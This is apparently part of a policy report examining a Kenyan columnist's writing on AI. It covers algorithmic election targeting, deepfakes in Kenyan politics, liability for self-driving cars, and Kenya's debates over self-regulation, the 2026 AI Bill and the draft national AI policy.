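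### Recommendations, advertisements and votes

Walubengo thinks the same predictions can influence voters. In February 2023, he wrote that people who see only what an algorithm picks for them, based on their likes and followers, miss other opinions they would once have come across in newspapers or conversation. The algorithms may also detect where these people are and what mood they are in. He warned that someone could then "weaponize them" for or against a political cause.

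In November 2023, Walubengo applied this to elections. He wrote that recommender systems could swing a vote without voters knowing they were being nudged, and cited Cambridge Analytica as evidence. This British political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of them without their consent, and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It claimed that it could predict people's personalities and choose advertisements to suit them.

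His example only partly fits his warning. A social network's recommender system usually picks posts to keep people looking at the screen, and it may affect their politics without anyone intending it. Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, sold its services to campaigns that wanted to show particular advertisements to particular people. A voter might not notice either, but a ban on personal targeting in political advertising would not change the ordinary news feed.

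Investigators established that the firm had misused data, but they did not establish that it had swung an election. Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available technology. Her office also found that some people inside the firm doubted the accuracy of its predictions.

Research on whether targeted advertising can sway voters is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, showed Facebook advertisements to more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to a person's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than unmatched ones. But they were for products such as cosmetics, and it is easier to persuade people to try a new product than to change parties. Kalla and Broockman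 (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in the United States. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose. Few of those experiments tested online advertising, so they don't rule out an effect from it.

A small effect could still matter in a close contest such as Kenya's 2022 presidential election, which William Ruto won by about 233,000 votes out of more than 14 million. Walubengo was right to treat hidden targeting as a risk, but he overstated the evidence when he cited Cambridge Analytica as a documented case of swinging elections.

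He could have used an example from Kenya. In 2018 Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast secret recordings in which a Cambridge Analytica executive boasted of running nearly every part of Uhuru Kenyatta's presidential campaigns in 2013 and 2017. Nation's *How deepfakes could make Kenyan politics murkier* states that the firm's work manipulated earlier Kenyan results. The recordings do not prove that, because an executive trying to win a new client has good reason to exaggerate his past work.

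### Election technology and deepfakes

The only piece by Walubengo on election technology found so far is about voter registers, not AI. He wrote *Kenya Elections* (Walubengo, 2022) for a series of KICTANet blogs on 28 July, less than two weeks before the general election. KICTANet had sent 87 observers of election technology to 21 counties.

He pointed out that the main political camps had switched positions since 2017. That year, the opposition alliance wanted digital identification of voters, while the governing Jubilee party pushed through a law allowing other methods if the machines failed. By 2022, politicians from the old opposition were defending paper registers, and former Jubilee members were defending the machines. Walubengo accepted that digital systems fail, but he thought paper was easier to abuse because a dishonest official could mark absent people as having voted. A fingerprint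 machine records who came, when they came and which official cleared them.

This argument is sensible as long as outsiders can inspect the records, because an audit trail that the electoral commission keeps to itself does little to reassure the losing side. Outsiders could not always inspect them in 2017. The Supreme Court annulled that year's presidential election partly because the commission had not given the full access to its computer servers that the court had ordered.

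False information was also a problem in both elections, with little help from AI, and a perfect voter register would not have stopped it. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya must win election disinformation fight* describes fabricated opinion polls, doctored images and misleading videos that spread on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp in 2017. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported that in 2022 anonymous bloggers, possibly linked to an Israeli hacking firm, shared forged documents that undermined confidence in the presidential result.

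No column by Walubengo on deepfakes or on AI in the 2027 election campaign has been found. A deepfake is video, sound or an image made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. His colleague Indeje did raise the wider danger in March 2023, when he began his recommendation of the early AI columns by quoting a warning about "large-scale disinformation" from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

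Kenyans have since seen a good deal of it. In one video, Kipchumba Murkomen, the cabinet secretary for the interior, appears to call himself a failure, admit he only wanted expensive watches and belts, and resign. The Eastleigh Voice's *How artificial intelligence deepfakes, disinformation could shape Kenya's 2027 elections* describes it as one of two viral videos that started a debate about AI in politics. The confession is so absurd that many viewers must have taken it as a joke. The German broadcaster DW also found that Kenya's online activists were using AI-made protest songs and satirical deepfakes as the government tightened its control of social media.

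A high-ranking official shared a fake CNN video, according to People Daily. It was apparently the same video that Oketch, in *Deepfakes, the thin line between seeing and believing*, describes as an attempt to defend Kenya's hosting of a Sudanese armed group for peace talks. The fake helped the government's side, and the official either failed to check it or did not care. People Daily also reports that people use AI-made sexual images to discredit female politicians, journalists and activists, and that many women respond by censoring themselves or leaving public life. This can affect an election by reducing the number of women willing to stand.

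These cases differ from the manipulation Walubengo warned about. He was worried about software that quietly chooses what each voter sees, even if everything it shows them is true. The Murkomen video was false, and anyone could watch it. The two problems can combine, since recommender systems help videos go viral and may not show the correction to the same people. But a voter who understood his columns about profiling would not have learned from them to check whether a video was real.

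Bitange Ndemo, Walubengo's former task force chairman, told the Nation that a politician could also insult opponents on camera and then say the recording was a deepfake. Walubengo argued for digital voter registers because they record who did what and when. A video forwarded on WhatsApp usually comes with no such record, so it is hard to trace the source of a fake, and people can easily deny that a real video is genuine.

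## What rules for AI does he want Kenya to adopt?

Walubengo wants Kenya to regulate AI lightly. He proposes a code of conduct that companies and civil society groups would write and public authorities would endorse and oversee. In 2024 he added industry standards and supervised trials of new products. His earliest column on the subject proposed no rules. In it he raised the problem of who should answer for harm done by an AI system, which a code of conduct would do little to solve.

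### The self-driving car

In *AI*, his column of 17 January 2023, Walubengo asks the reader to imagine riding to work in a self-driving car on a Kenyan street in 2035. The car runs over a school child who jumps out from a blind spot. The police usually lecture the driver and take their licence, but this car has no driver. The passenger, late to teach a class, tells the officer to scan a code on the windscreen for the owner's contacts, then leaves in an ordinary taxi.

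Walubengo listed six parties that might be to blame: the manufacturer, the owner, the software engineers, the passenger, the insurer and the phone company whose 5G network the car depends on. When he returned to the example in November 2023, he left out the owner and the insurer. He suggested that the network might have delivered the stop signal late, or that the passenger might have failed to use the human override. Both times he concluded that there were no clear answers.

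His first list mixes the question of who caused the accident with who pays the child's hospital bill. An insurer doesn't cause crashes but often pays for them. Self-driving cars challenge the idea that individuals are responsible for their actions, which Marshall (2026), in *Whose Responsibility*, calls a founding principle of law. A 2018 British law deals with part of the problem by requiring the insurer of a car that was driving itself to compensate the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under such a law, the child's family wouldn't have to prove whether the sensors, the software or the network failed, which few families could afford to do.

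The phone company is also less likely to be at fault than Walubengo supposes. Driverless taxis in American cities make their driving decisions on board, and a car that needed a prompt 5G signal to brake would be badly designed.

In the second half of the column, the passenger reaches the university and sets a programming assignment meant to take a week. Every student uses ChatGPT and submits it by the coffee break, and some answers are better than the marking scheme. Walubengo asks whether the university should block the tool. He seems to doubt that it should, since it is training these students to build such tools, but again he proposes no rule.

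### A code of conduct with official oversight

Ten months later, in his column of 21 November 2023, Walubengo proposed self-regulation as a "sweet spot" between strict rules and no rules. He wrote that the United States approached AI through safety and security and the European Union through human rights and data protection, while China's philosophy remained unclear. He argued that because each wants to be first, strict rules slow developers down and give an advantage to competitors in unregulated markets, while having no rules would let irresponsible AI spread.

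Under the self-regulation Walubengo proposes, industry and civil society would agree on a code and present it to the authorities "for endorsement and oversight", so companies wouldn't simply police themselves. Specialists often call this co-regulation. Official oversight matters because a company can drop a purely voluntary promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. But Walubengo doesn't say what the authorities could do to a company that broke the code or refused to sign it.

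A short law on a single subject, such as compensation for accidents, also falls between the two bad extremes, so being between them is not enough to make self-regulation the right choice.

Walubengo mentions existential danger once in the column, when he writes that unregulated environments pose "significant—some would claim—existential dangers". He attributes the word "existential" to unnamed others, and doesn't explain how AI could threaten humanity's survival or say whether he agrees. The harms he goes on to describe are more ordinary, such as image recognition that wrongly identifies people as criminals.

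### The four layers of the AI pyramid

Walubengo concedes that self-regulation "may not address all the multiple dimensions" of AI. He sorts these dimensions using the AI pyramid of Jovan Kurbalija, director of the think tank Diplo Foundation. The pyramid divides AI into four layers, and Walubengo raises Kenyan concerns at each.

| Layer | His concern | What he asks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Kenya buys computing power and storage from richer countries | How should Kenya respond to the cost? |
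| Data | Collection, bias, copyright and low-level labelling work | How can Kenyans get the better jobs, and should data owners receive more of the value? |
| Models | Accidents, surveillance, mistaken identity and hidden influence on voters | Who is liable, and how should Kenya respond to harmful decisions? |
| Applications | "Wanjiku", the ordinary Kenyan, may type in sensitive information without knowing where it goes | What else will the system's owners do with it, and who deserves credit for AI-assisted work? |

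He doesn't return to self-regulation after introducing the pyramid, so he never says which layers a code would be enough for. A code looks most useful for applications, where companies could promise to tell Wanjiku in plain language what happens to her information, and a regulator could check that they do. It would not make computing power cheaper; that would take public money or better terms from suppliers. For models, a code could require companies to test their systems before selling them, but companies could not use it to decide what they owe an injured child who never agreed to the code.

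### The case against heavy regulation

Walubengo took a clearer position in *AI Regulation*, his column of 5 March 2024. He called demands for comprehensive regulation understandable but spent most of the column arguing against them, using the European Union's AI Act as his example of a heavy approach.

Walubengo argues that Africa has few AI products of its own, so governments should think about nurturing an industry before regulating it. This is a good reason not to burden Kenyan start-ups. But most of the AI that Kenyans use comes from abroad, so if Kenya wrote no rules in order to protect its start-ups, it would also leave Google and OpenAI unregulated.

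He also warns that a country may pass an AI law and then find it lacks the people and tools to enforce it, while the technology changes faster than the law. This lack of capacity is a serious problem, but it also affects his own proposal, because officials who cannot enforce a law will also struggle to judge whether a code is any good or whether a company is following it. A code is at least easier to revise than an Act of Parliament.

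He thinks heavy rules favour the technology giants, which can afford to comply, and drive other developers underground or to countries with weaker laws. Large companies also have an advantage in drafting codes, because they can pay staff to attend the meetings. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Safaricom all had speakers at the 2023 roundtable, alongside smaller Kenyan organisations, according to KICTANet's *AI in Kenya*. A Kenyan law can cover any system used in Kenya, wherever its maker is based, so moving abroad would not necessarily free a developer from it. The law would be harder to enforce against a company with no office or money in the country.

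His last argument is that differences between countries make common rules difficult. He then writes that a "one-size-fits-all" global framework "may be needed" to accommodate diverse needs. He probably means that such a framework would not suit those needs, since the rest of the passage supports that reading.

For emerging markets, he recommends self-regulation, industry standards and regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a trial in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before general release. But a strict law can include sandboxes too, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up. The Act also puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, leaving much ordinary software with few new obligations.

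The March column keeps November's basic position but leans further towards industry. Walubengo still wants regulators to endorse the code, but he now writes of "industry self-regulation backed by clear moral principles" and no longer gives civil society a part in drafting it. He cites companies' internal guidelines as a good sign without asking whether the companies follow them. He doesn't mention existential danger. As an alternative to heavy regulation, he cites a KICTANet AI policy framework, probably the policy brief that Kivuva (2024) had introduced two weeks earlier in *Crafting Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Destiny*. If so, he was recommending the approach of a network he belongs to.

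### Media, advertising and credit cards

In November 2023, Walubengo supported self-regulation by pointing out that the media, advertising and credit card industries already practise it. He didn't explain how it works in any of them or whether it works well.

Credit cards are probably his best example. The large card companies jointly wrote a security standard for every business that handles card numbers, and they enforce it through contracts. A shop that ignores it may have to pay penalties or lose the ability to take cards. The card industry also has a strong reason to enforce the standard, because fraud costs it money. No equivalent group controls access to AI. A cloud company could cut off a customer who misused its computers, but a developer who has downloaded a free model can run it elsewhere. When lending software wrongly rejects a trader, the trader bears most of the loss.

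Newspapers and advertisements are different because the public can see them. A reader who spots a false claim can complain, and the publisher can print a correction. If software filters out someone's job application, the applicant may never learn this and so may never complain. Kenya's media are also a doubtful example of self-regulation, since Parliament established the Media Council by law.

A code for AI would therefore need some features that Walubengo leaves out. Companies would have to tell people when software had made a decision about them, and give an outsider access to the system to investigate complaints. Both are easier to secure with at least some legislation behind the code.

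### What Kenya has done

When Walubengo wrote his March 2024 column, Kenyans were already arguing about an AI bill that the Robotics Society of Kenya had proposed in 2023, which he didn't mention. Kiprono (2024) explained in *Kenya's AI regulatory model must consider global trends, human rights* that the bill would have created a professional body for robotics and AI, similar to the Law Society. Practitioners would have run the body, which made it self-regulation of a sort, but it would also have had the power to license them. In a reply to Uwera's *Sharing Insights* (2025), Alex Gakuru said he had led the efforts to "kill" the bill, which in his view had "really nothing addressing AI regulation" beyond its title. A parliamentary committee was still discussing it in June 2024, according to Business Daily's *Why Kenya should delay AI laws*, but the bill went no further.

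The government's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, launched in March 2025, is much closer to what Walubengo wanted. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* lists its regulatory steps: a national policy, a "soft regulatory framework", sandboxes, and an Act as AI matures in Kenya. The main difference is that the government plans to legislate eventually, while Walubengo doesn't say when a law would be appropriate. The strategy needs about 152 billion shillings over five years, but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026).

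Work on the policy began in November 2025 with a workshop that the ICT ministry held with KICTANet and UK International Development (TechAfrica News, 2025). KICTANet became the lead implementing partner, and an adviser at the British High Commission told iAfrica that Britain's role was to fund the process and offer expertise. Walubengo's network has thus been directly involved in preparing the policy, though this doesn't show that he wrote any of it.

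The ministry published a draft policy for comment in mid-2026. It would set up an AI council and apply stricter rules to riskier systems. According to Khusoko, a Kenyan news site, existing systems would have two years to complete a risk assessment, or three if high-risk, and personal, non-commercial use would be exempt. The draft also addresses some of the questions Walubengo raised with his pyramid. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans, note that it covers domestic computing capacity, the use of creative works as training data, and foreign providers whose systems Kenyans use. A policy this broad would be hard to describe as a soft touch, but it would not itself be binding.

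CIPESA, an organisation that works on technology policy in East and Southern Africa, wanted the council to be more independent and to have explicit powers to audit and enforce. It also asked for a civil society seat on the top steering committee (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). Walubengo's 2023 proposal would have involved civil society from the start.

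Senator Karen Nyamu proposed an Artificial Intelligence Bill without waiting for the policy. The Bill, published in February 2026, would have created an AI commissioner who could inspect premises and impose fines. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) sets out four levels of risk. High-risk systems include those used in health, education, farming, finance and employment, and anyone deploying one would first have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights. Serious offences would have carried a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both.

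The Bill included the sandboxes Walubengo had asked for, but it made breaking a sandbox's conditions a serious offence, so a small company might reasonably decide that taking part wasn't worth the risk. CIPIT also found that the Bill gave too little detail on how sandboxes would work and no clear criteria for sorting systems by risk.

Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's ICT committee rejected the Bill in October 2026 because its penalties were too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young sector. Walubengo had made much the same objections to heavy regulation in 2024, but no column by him on the Bill has been found, nor any evidence that he influenced the committee. By 4 December, the committee had advised that legislation should wait for a national policy, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee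 Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

Kenya therefore still has neither a dedicated AI law nor a code of the kind Walubengo described. The nearest thing is a draft code of practice that the Kenya Bureau of Standards released in 2024 and, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, has yet to finalise. Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports industry leaders' view that self-regulation is already established, giving Nation Media Group's AI policy as an example. But a company policy drafted without outsiders and not officially endorsed does not meet his definition.

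Kenya has made the least progress on liability. The rejected Bill's fines and prison terms would have punished offenders but would not have paid an injured child's hospital bill. Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* cites analysts who saw gaps in the Bill's treatment of liability. The draft policy leaves liability to future legislation, which Issaias and Khaoma say would divide it among developers, deployers, operators, vendors and users and provide for insurance. A law on compensation alone would fit Walubengo's preference for light regulation, because it would need no AI commissioner or licences. It could still burden start-ups, which would find insurance harder to afford than Google would.
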